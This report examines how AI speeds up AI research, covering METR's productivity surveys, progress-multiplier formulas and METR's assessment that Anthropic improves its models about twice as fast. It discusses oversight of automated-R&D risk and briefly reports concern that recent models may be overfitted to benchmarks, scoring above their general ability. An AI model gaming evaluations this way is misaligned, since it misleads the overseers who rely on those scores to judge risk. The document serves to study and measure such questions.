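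METR (2026) suspects that respondents have a weaker measure in mind, the speedup on the tasks they do now. "Cadillac tasks" can push that figure well above the gain in useful work.

### METR's objections to the February survey

Anthropic relied on the same 16 people to help decide whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the model could not automate research, relying mainly on staff who said it could not replace an entry-level researcher. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic's evidence established this.

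METR considered the small sample a minor problem and objected more to the answer options. The question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have chosen the same answer. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage.

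The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter precautions, and its opening line told staff that Anthropic would use their answers to help rule that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also sent follow-up messages to five people whose first answers implied a higher risk, and reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. It later told METR that one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think the messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of them.

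These criticisms all concern the replacement question, and they suggest that staff may have understated what the model could do. METR's 2025 trial suggests that people overstate how much AI helps them. So the same sixteen people could have overestimated their uplift and underestimated the model's capability in the same survey. METR's doubts about whether anybody can give calibrated answers apply to both estimates.

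### Asking about value instead of speed

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders. METR asked them one question about speed and three about the value of their work. The median answer was 3 on the speed question and between 1.4 and 2 on the value questions.

METR's questions about value produced meaningfully different answers depending on how they were worded. One asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked what fraction of the value people would have produced without AI. METR worded the second question so that the two answers should roughly correspond. Someone who would have needed twice as long, for example, should also say that they would have produced half as much. A company that asked only one of these questions would have published its median as the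 uplift, with no sign that a different wording would have changed it.

METR also asked people to estimate past and future uplift for one of the value questions. The median respondent put it at 1.3 in March 2025, 2 in March 2026 and 2.5 in March 2027. March 2025 fell during METR's original trial, in which developers believed their speedup was 1.25 when it was 0.84. The survey respondents were mostly different people doing different work, so the comparison doesn't prove them wrong, but it is a reason to doubt the trend's starting point.

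METR examined the seven people who claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two value questions. It found published work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Another of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in quantity than in value. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more realistic or just more pessimistic.

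The sample has weaknesses too. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many of the other respondents came through its staff's professional contacts. The survey measures only self-reported value, so it can't show whether the work was sound or how much time colleagues spent checking it.

METR recommends that AI companies define the quantity they are asking about, survey more people, and put the question to managers or productivity researchers, who may judge a team's output with less bias than the team itself. Managers would still have to estimate what the team would produce without AI, and they have an interest in the answer if their company wants its staff to use AI.

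Survey respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because some people named more than their entire estimated wage, and because employers, who gain most from the extra work, weren't surveyed. It suggests a version in which some respondents would actually lose their tools for a month.

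## How is an AI research progress multiplier calculated?

Trials and surveys like METR's show how AI changes people's own work. A progress multiplier is how much faster the AI systems they build improve. Companies and forecasters have to calculate it from something easier to observe, such as how much code staff write. The calculation is short, but several of its inputs are guesses.

### The definition

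*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems to speed up its own research. By early 2026 in the story, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI assistants, so its progress multiplier is 1.5.

The multiplier covers only better algorithms, including both new kinds of system, such as the large language models that replaced game-playing programs at the front of the field, and more efficient ways of doing existing tasks. It excludes gains from using more computing power, and *AI 2027* attributes only about half of current progress to algorithms. The multiplier includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments.

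In the forecast that accompanies the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in more detail how they compare a project with AI to the same project without it. The project without AI can still use AI in what they call a "static role". For example, it can train a new model on text that an older model wrote, or run experiments on AI systems. It can't have AI write the code, choose the experiments or improve the training process.

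Both versions have the staff OpenBrain would have if hiring had continued on its past trend. This matters because a real company might stop hiring once agents do much of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland use OpenBrain's staff and computing power as the standard for every company, which makes multipliers comparable between companies. They admit that this also makes a multiplier less relevant to any particular company, and they aren't sure it was the right choice.

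The multiplier is a relative speed, so a large one needn't last. Suppose human researchers halve the cost of training a certain model every year and would run out of improvements after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but the same improvements would run out after 18 to 37 days.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replaced its forecasting model in December 2025 and renamed the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift", though it is still a progress multiplier and not a researcher uplift. The group had found several faults in its earlier forecast of when AI would automate coding. That forecast assumed that a lasting twofold speedup would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency, which ignored that ideas get harder to find. It also credited AI systems that fell short of full coding automation with too much uplift,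 partly because of a bug. Correcting these two faults made the forecast date about two years later. The old forecast had also treated labour as the only input to software progress, and adding research compute delayed the date by about another year.

### From merged code to researcher uplift

Kwa argued in July 2026 that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies a researcher uplift above two. This conclusion depends on how much of a researcher's job is coding, and on what happens to the rest of the job when code becomes easier to produce.

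Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, like the invented team, and AI makes coding eight times faster but helps with nothing else. Research that took 160 hours now takes 10 hours of coding and 80 hours of other work. If every piece of research still needs the same mix of coding and other work as before, the uplift is 160/90, or 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), about 1.78.

But researchers may change the proportions of code and other work. When code is quick to write, a researcher might replace some thinking with code by trying ten versions of an experiment instead of spending two days working out which one is best. Economists often describe this kind of substitution with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. With equal weights, the value of the research is the square root of the product of code and other work.

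METR used the same rule for its engineer who writes documents and pull requests, and the best plan is still to spend half the time on each kind of work. The engineer then produces eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, so the value of the research rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

The square-root rule is consistent with Anthropic's figure, but the fixed mix isn't. With a fixed mix, code and research rise together, so researchers who code eight times faster would merge only 1.78 times as much code. Even if AI wrote code instantly, they couldn't merge more than twice as much. So if merged code rose eightfold, either researchers are using code in place of other work or much of the extra code has little value.

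Kwa tests how much the answer depends on substitution with a more general formula. Its "elasticity of substitution", written σ, measures how easily code can replace other work. The mix is fixed when σ is 0, and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas when σ is 1. If AI makes coding g times faster per hour, and coding used to take half of researchers' time, then:

- researcher uplift U = [0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1))
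- increase in code = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Kwa sets the increase in code at 8 and works out what else has to be true.

| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift changes surprisingly little with σ, which measures how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for them to merge eight times as much code. That speedup frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a modest speedup is enough to explain the rise. The stability is partly a coincidence, because the effect of σ almost cancels out when code output has risen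 about 7.4 times.

This is why Kwa prefers to start from the amount of code rather than the speed of coding. If we knew only that researchers code eight times faster per hour, the same formula would give an uplift of 1.78 at an elasticity of 0 and 4.5 at an elasticity of 2. Anthropic could narrow the possibilities by publishing how its researchers now divide their time. Kwa already finds it implausible that they spend only 3.5% of their time coding.

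The assumption that coding used to take half of researchers' time matters more. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people said was reasonable. If coding took 30% of the time, the Cobb-Douglas uplift would be 8^0.3, or 1.87, and if it took 70%, the uplift would be 4.3. The conclusion that uplift exceeds two therefore holds only if coding took more than a third of researchers' time. Kwa also assumes that AI helps only with code. If it made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

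### How much of the code is worth having?

These calculations treat new and old lines of code as equally useful. AI probably speeds up unimportant coding more than important coding, so Kwa also tries a version that separates them. In one case, AI makes low-stakes coding 23 times faster and high-stakes coding about three times faster, which gives an uplift of about 2.5. Across the cases Kwa considers plausible, the uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66.

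AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers worked on tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per finished task when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a central estimate but calls it "sketchy". Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives a real increase of about 4.4 times, which produces an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08 in the version with two kinds of code.

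Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code by the first of these quarters, and the newer models don't seem to be much wordier than the older ones. The argument is reasonable, though Kwa concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it grow longer.

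It doesn't deal with "Cadillac tasks", though. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram the links between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's whole statistical method for a single check.

Another METR researcher, Nate Rush, thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy, and that about half of it might have very little value. The real increase in code would then be closer to 2.5 times than 8 times, and Rush says "the argument falls apart". By the square-root rule, the uplift would be about 1.6 times.

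Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, but a range of about 1.6 to 2.8 is easier to defend, given Rush's objection and how little data there is on wordiness or low-value code. Even that range assumes that researchers spent half their time coding. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had guessed at about 1.55, with low confidence, for Anthropic's technical staff after the release of Claude Mythos Preview.

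In its update for the second quarter of 2026, AI Futures reports Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that AI now makes coding at AI companies twice as fast. Kokotajlo treats METR's result of 1.04 as something like a lower bound. He also considers a fourfold average from Anthropic's staff survey and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for research labour as a whole. A simple version of the forecast assumes that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubles every five months. Kokotajlo expects AI to be able to replace a company's coders when the speedup reaches about 20.

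That takes about 44 months starting from 1.04, about 21 months starting from 2, and about 13 months starting from 4. A forecaster would therefore get very different dates depending on which of the three sources they took at face value.

### From researcher uplift to faster progress

Faster researchers still have to share a limited amount of computing power. In the Redwood Research post about Mythos, Greenblatt models the speed of algorithmic progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, where labour is how fast the staff effectively work, including AI's help.

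This kind of labour isn't the same as code output. A comment on Redwood Research's blog points out that people working several times faster without AI would still write less code than people working at normal speed with it, because writing code by hand would still take more effort. The faster workers would spend the extra time on other things.

The two exponents add up to one because Greenblatt assumes that researchers who worked twice as fast and had twice the computing power would make progress twice as fast. Doubling only their speed multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and doubling only the computing power multiplies it by 1.37.

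If research compute stays fixed, the progress multiplier is the researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 1.78 then gives a multiplier of 1.37, and an uplift of 2.83 gives 1.77. Like the multiplier in *AI 2027*, these figures cover only algorithmic progress.

Overall AI progress speeds up less than algorithmic progress does, since part of it comes from bigger training runs. Suppose a company's models would have gained 10 points on some test this year without AI's help, 5 from better algorithms and 5 from more computing power. With a multiplier of 1.37, the algorithms contribute 6.9 points instead of 5, so the total gain is 11.9 points and overall progress is 1.19 times as fast.

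| | Fixed mix of work | Code can replace other work (equal-weight Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding speedup | 8 | 8 |
| Increase in merged code | 1.78 | 8 |
| Researcher uplift | 1.78 | 2.83 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.37 | 1.77 |
| Overall progress, if half comes from software | 1.19 | 1.39 |

Both 50% shares are illustrative. The coding-time share is Kwa's round number, and the software share follows *AI 2027*. Greenblatt thinks software supplies about two thirds of progress, which would raise the values in the last row to 1.25 and 1.51.

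Research compute is also hard to keep fixed in practice, because coding agents run on chips that could be running experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a report by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If agents took a tenth of the compute that experiments would otherwise have had, the multipliers for algorithmic progress would fall from 1.37 to 1.31 and from 1.77 to 1.69.

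### Ways around a bottleneck

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a hundredfold speedup in coding would make algorithmic progress about five times faster. Their estimate considered how a company might change its use of computing power when its researchers are waiting for more of it.

One estimate multiplies several factors. Teams normally share machines, with one team running experiments while another writes code. If coding took almost no time, a company could give all its machines to its most important project for a while, speeding up research by an estimated factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments would add a factor of 1.2 to 2, and catching bugs before a run and stopping failed runs early would together add another 1.2 to 2. More elaborate experiments would add 1.1 to 1.5. Copies of one AI system might share the same blind spots, so the estimate also includes a factor of 0.8 to 1. The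 product is about 5.8, and the final estimate is 5.

They acknowledge that every factor is a guess. The result is higher than Greenblatt's formula would give if researchers spent half their time coding. A hundredfold coding speedup would then mean a researcher uplift of about 2 if researchers kept the same mix of tasks, and 10 under the square-root rule. The formula turns these into progress multipliers of 1.5 and 3.5. Most of the difference probably comes from the assumption that a company would reorganise its experiments around code that is quick to write, which the formula allows for only loosely.

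Kokotajlo and Lifland also reject the claim that a task AI can't speed up sets a hard ceiling on progress. This claim applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that also explains the ceiling of 2 under a fixed mix of work. They reply that AI could also improve the choice of experiments. If each experiment taught researchers three times as much, progress could more than double without anyone working faster.

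Better judgement from AI would get around the ceiling on the multiplier, but AI isn't yet providing much of it. Kwa quotes Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that its acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". While that remains true, the work that AI doesn't speed up will limit the multiplier.

### Where the exponents come from

Greenblatt chose the exponents 0.55 and 0.45 by judgement, and also considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order. In the worked example, lowering labour's exponent to 0.3 reduces the progress multipliers from 1.37 and 1.77 to 1.19 and 1.37, while raising it to 0.7 increases them to 1.50 and 2.07. Anthropic's code figure is therefore compatible with AI making algorithms improve anywhere from 19% faster to more than twice as fast.

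Anthropic and Greenblatt disagree about how large an uplift would double overall progress. The Mythos system card estimates about 40, roughly ten times the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff had reported. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this and calculates about 5.3. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't check its figure. But Greenblatt's formula gives 40 if labour's exponent is 0.3 and software supplies half of progress, which puts Anthropic's estimate at the edge of what Greenblatt considers plausible. The disagreement could come from different values for these two parameters, which nobody has measured.

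One way to estimate the exponents is to ask researchers how much they would slow down with less computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland report an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their present speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies needs more computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth.

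That last figure implies an exponent for compute of about 0.45, the same as Greenblatt's. The six researchers' own answer implies an exponent of 0.22, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjustments account for the difference, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The same six people said that ten times as much computing power would make them only 1.18 times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.07. If losing computing power hurts much more than gaining it helps, no single pair of exponents fits every case. AI makes researchers faster without giving them more machines, so they have less computing power per hour's worth of work, just as they would if they had lost machines. The exponent on computing power should then rise as AI improves, and the exponent on labour should fall. Partly for this reason, Greenblatt recommends the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

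Economists can also estimate exponents from what companies spend. Suppose a company spends $55 million a year on researchers and $45 million on experiments. If it splits its budget as well as it can, an extra dollar buys the same amount of research whether it goes to researchers or experiments, because otherwise the company would have moved money from one to the other. Hiring 1% more researchers costs $550,000, which is 0.55% of the budget, so it adds 0.55% to the research. Labour's exponent is therefore 0.55, the same as its share of spending.

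Cunningham and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs, but they found too little data to use it properly. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. Taken at face value, that suggests an exponent for labour well below Greenblatt's, though the cost of training models isn't the same as a whole research budget. They also cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs, but that doesn't show how much the company spent on experiments compared with salaries. They found no data on the cost of running AI models to do research.

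The method also assumes that companies correctly judge how much each input contributes to research. If a company overrates its star researchers and pays them accordingly, its spending will make labour look more important than it is. Cunningham and colleagues accept that in that case spending shares show only what the company believes about each input's importance.

Spending shares also can't show how easily labour and computing power replace each other when one grows much faster. An earlier attempt to estimate this from changes in their relative prices was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This is hard to estimate partly because researchers may need larger experiments as models grow, so a company that buys more computing power may not be using it to replace anyone.

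Other modellers leave labour out completely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on research compute and on how far algorithms have already advanced. Labour's exponent is in effect zero, so making researchers faster would not speed up progress. This is a reasonable simplification for studying a slowdown in compute growth, but taken literally, it would put every company's progress multiplier at exactly 1 until AI saved compute as well as time.

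Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to give teams random amounts of labour and research compute and compare the results. Because that would be expensive, they suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how many times as much progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Greenblatt's formula predicts answers of 1.46, 1.37 and 2, respectively. But doubling the number of researchers is less useful than having the same researchers work twice as fast, because more people have to coordinate and some work can't be divided. Managers' answers would therefore probably understate labour's exponent for the kind of speedup Greenblatt has in mind.

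The conversion from labour to progress also affects whether AI progress could feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this would require research effort to rise by 15% for each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' scores on many tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If research effort had risen fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's survey might suggest, the rise would be about 9% a point, short of the estimated 15%.

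But the fourfold figure measures people's productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that labour is only part of research. Greenblatt's formula would convert it into about a 2.1-fold increase in research effort, or only about 5% a point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return on each point to increase as models improve, so neither figure rules out a later acceleration. In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model.

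### What a published multiplier must state

A company that publishes a multiplier should first state what is getting faster. Under the same assumptions, the worked example gives multipliers of 8 for code, 2.83 for researchers, 1.77 for algorithms and 1.39 for overall progress, and a company could truthfully report any of them as the effect of AI.

A report of a multiplier should also describe the comparison behind it. Kwa compares Anthropic's code output with 2021 to 2024, while Cunningham and colleagues describe the same eightfold rise as having happened since 2024. The choice of baseline matters if output was already growing during those years. Both are comparisons over time, so AI may not account for all of the rise. Anthropic's figure is also an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so the typical researcher may have gained much less, and some contributors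 may not do research.

The company should then give the numbers that convert one quantity into another: the share of time that researchers spent coding, how easily code replaces other work, the exponents for labour and research compute, and software's share of overall progress. It should also state whether the computing power its agents use reduces the amount available for experiments. If it doesn't know one of these numbers, it can publish a range.

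A usable statement might read: "In the second quarter of 2026, AI made our algorithms improve 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast as they would have with the tools of 2021 to 2024 and the same staff and research compute. We assume that coding used to take half of our researchers' time, and that the exponent on labour is 0.55." A reader who thinks the exponent is 0.3 could then work out that the range should be 1.2 to 1.4.

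## What did outside evaluators find when they measured Anthropic's acceleration?

Kwa's calculation starts from the code that Anthropic's staff merge and needs several assumptions to get from there to AI progress. An evaluator can instead start from the models, checking whether they are improving faster than they used to and then working out how much of any speedup AI caused. METR did this in the assessment it published on 5 November 2026, which is the source of the claim that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast.

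### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic invited METR to examine its data and interview its staff, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The work ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. That comes to roughly half a year of one person's work.

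Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed the team, which includes data on pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) and reinforcement learning (a later stage, in which the model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeded). The team also saw how much computing power each stage used, test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, forecasts for a future model, staff numbers and employee surveys. Lorica notes that the team did not have free use of Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

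The published report omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic said it wanted to keep back "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, though, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

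METR took no payment but accepted free tokens from Anthropic, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Anthropic may have wanted to look fast because it was about to sell shares, or slower because its safety policy treats a doubling as a warning sign.

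### From test scores to a slope

The benchmark evidence is the part outsiders can examine in some detail. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the index to summarise a model's results on many tests in one score. A plain average would be misleading because the tests differ in difficulty and few models have been tested on all of them.

Epoch AI instead uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. The method gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and predicts the model's score on the test as

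score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. When a is 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A model one unit better should score 73%, and a model two units better 88%. Software then searches for the values of C, D and a that come closest to reproducing all the known scores at once. A model that has taken only some of the tests still gets a capability estimate, provided that enough other models have taken the same ones.

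The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale of its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic's version, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of unofficial notes on an Anthropic model card. Only a few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so scores on the two indices aren't directly comparable.

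Outsiders don't know exactly what the internal tests contain. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a spring 2026 post, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index has more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. Todd also relays a complaint that Anthropic set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, which makes its scores too high. That error would distort comparisons between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's, but not a comparison of Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress, because shifting or stretching the whole scale changes both slopes in the same proportion.

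To detect acceleration, Anthropic plots its models' scores against time, fits a line with one bend, and divides the slope after the bend by the slope before it. METR compared the period since October 2025 with the period before it and got a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

### Why other methods give 1.1 or 2.9

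The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows for noise in the data but assumes that the method is right. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied the method. The lowest estimate is well below the interval, so a reader who sees only the interval will think the result is firmer than it is.

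Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's own system cards, to 1.9. Their scores also make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single leap with Mythos, its largest family of models, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that one can argue this from public models alone.

A bigger leap at Mythos would still reduce the change in slope. Todd notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times larger, and a company can't enlarge its models fivefold every few months. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in a LessWrong comment, *dprkay's Shortform*, to allow for both a jump and a new slope. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new line ten weeks later, to give staff time to make use of Mythos, raised the ratio to 1.69.

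These are rough fits to points on a published chart. dprkay thinks the pace is now about double the old one, but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and took them to be different versions of the same pretrained model. If so, the chart has fewer independent data points than it appears.

The comparison also changes when it includes every developer's models, with the ratio falling to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its competitors' scores are misleading. EconoTimes reports that METR raised two related worries about its own estimate. Anthropic may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, and its recent models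 may be overfitted to the tests, so that they score higher than their general ability warrants.

### Is every point on the index worth the same?

Dividing one slope by another makes sense only if a point represents as much improvement near the top of the index as it does lower down. On the earthquake magnitude scale, for example, the steps from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7 are both one point, but each multiplies the energy released by about 32. Doubling an earthquake's magnitude is therefore very different from doubling its energy.

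Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap comes largely from the S-shaped formula, which treats the step from 50% to 73% as equal to the step from 73% to 88% on every test. Another curve might fit the scores nearly as well and give different gaps. People also write new tests to tell the latest models apart, so the tests get harder as the models improve. dprkay suggests this may make scores tend to rise in straight lines whatever the underlying progress.

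Suppose a company's best model scores 120, then 135 a year later, then 164 a year after that. The table shows the three models' scores on the index and on two other scales that rank them in the same order.

| Scale | Start | After one year | After two years | Second year's gain ÷ first year's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 120 | 135 | 164 | 1.9 |
| Natural logarithm of the points above 100 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 4.16 | 1.1 |
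| A quantity that doubles every ten points | 1 | 2.8 | 21.1 | 10 |

METR's time horizon, a well-known measure, behaves like the last row. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It grows exponentially when the index grows in a straight line. So the same models could support claims that progress barely sped up, doubled, or became ten times faster.

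This objection is weaker against "two years of progress in one" than against "twice as fast". On the old trend of 15 points a year, the company would have needed 1.93 years to go from 135 to 164, and it took one. Relabelling the scores doesn't change either length of time, so the result is the same in all three rows of the table. But the claim depends on a forecast that the old trend would have continued as a straight line on the index, into scores that no model had yet reached. If each further point was going to be harder to gain, the old pace would have slowed and the true acceleration is larger than 1.9, while if points were going to get easier, it is smaller.

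A forecast of that kind can be partly checked against history. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took four measures and fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Epoch AI judged the curves mainly on their errors over the six months after the data used for fitting.

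The evidence for acceleration was strong on three of the four measures: Epoch AI's own index, METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics tests. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted any single measure about as well, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

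A single straight line gave the best predictions on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't been training models to work under these restrictions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change in pace.

The agreement between the three measures is helpful, but they aren't independent. All of them rely on programming and mathematics, so if benchmarks in those subjects distort the pace of progress, all three measures will distort it in a similar way. The break in Epoch AI's trend came in 2024, about a year before METR's, so straight-line forecasts on these measures have failed before. That is a reason for caution about the straight-line forecast that METR's comparison needs.

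Even a perfect scale would measure performance only on the kinds of tasks tested. METR confines its conclusion to "well-specified" tasks and says that the link to broader ability is uncertain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmark indices with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those of the tasks that AI handled at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

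A gap in level doesn't rule out an equal rate of improvement. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world task length grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. That finding is closer to METR's concern, though it covers another company and uses a different measure.

### A judgement of about two

METR's headline figure is its judgement that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR made this judgement separately rather than simply rounding up 1.9, and says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

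In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) stresses that the index is only one of the measures METR used, and that a wide range of other evidence for the acceleration was redacted. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version. METR drew on training data, benchmark scores, interviews and staff numbers, but the public version gives only one measure and a single overall figure. That figure may well be better than the 1.9 because it takes more into account, but outsiders can't see how METR weighed the different kinds of evidence.

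METR gave little weight to informal October polls on Anthropic's Slack, which included estimates that AI made staff up to twelve times as productive, because people had answered without much deliberation. That seems sensible given the trials in which developers misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

The result surprised several people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz says METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 or more. Forecasters who had recently expected 1.2 have reason to raise their estimates, though not necessarily to 2, given METR's own range.

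### How much of the doubling is due to AI?

To get a progress multiplier from the observed doubling of the pace, METR had to estimate how much of the change was due to AI. It guesses a majority, perhaps about 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence on this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Cotra adds that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current pace were redacted.

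Some researchers gave other explanations in the interviews. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes pointed to hiring, which one ranked as the most important factor and the other ranked in the top two. One researcher favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life", so for now its contribution presumably comes mostly through the people who use it.

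In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve AI assistance. Epoch AI's index bent upwards in 2024 because OpenAI's pace roughly doubled after it began training reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody attributed that doubling to coding agents, which were still poor in 2024. Anthropic's trend didn't bend until late 2025, when it changed by about the same factor, so Anthropic may have benefited from the same training methods a year later.

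This fits the public data fairly well, including the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when other companies' models join the comparison, since OpenAI's were already on the faster trend. METR partly agrees, because it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% is about why the pace is still high now. If Anthropic adopted a better training method once, its scores should settle onto a steeper straight line, as nostalgebraist says OpenAI's did, whereas if AI assistance is responsible, the line should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve. A few more models should help to tell these explanations apart, if the tests can still measure them. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already get most answers right.

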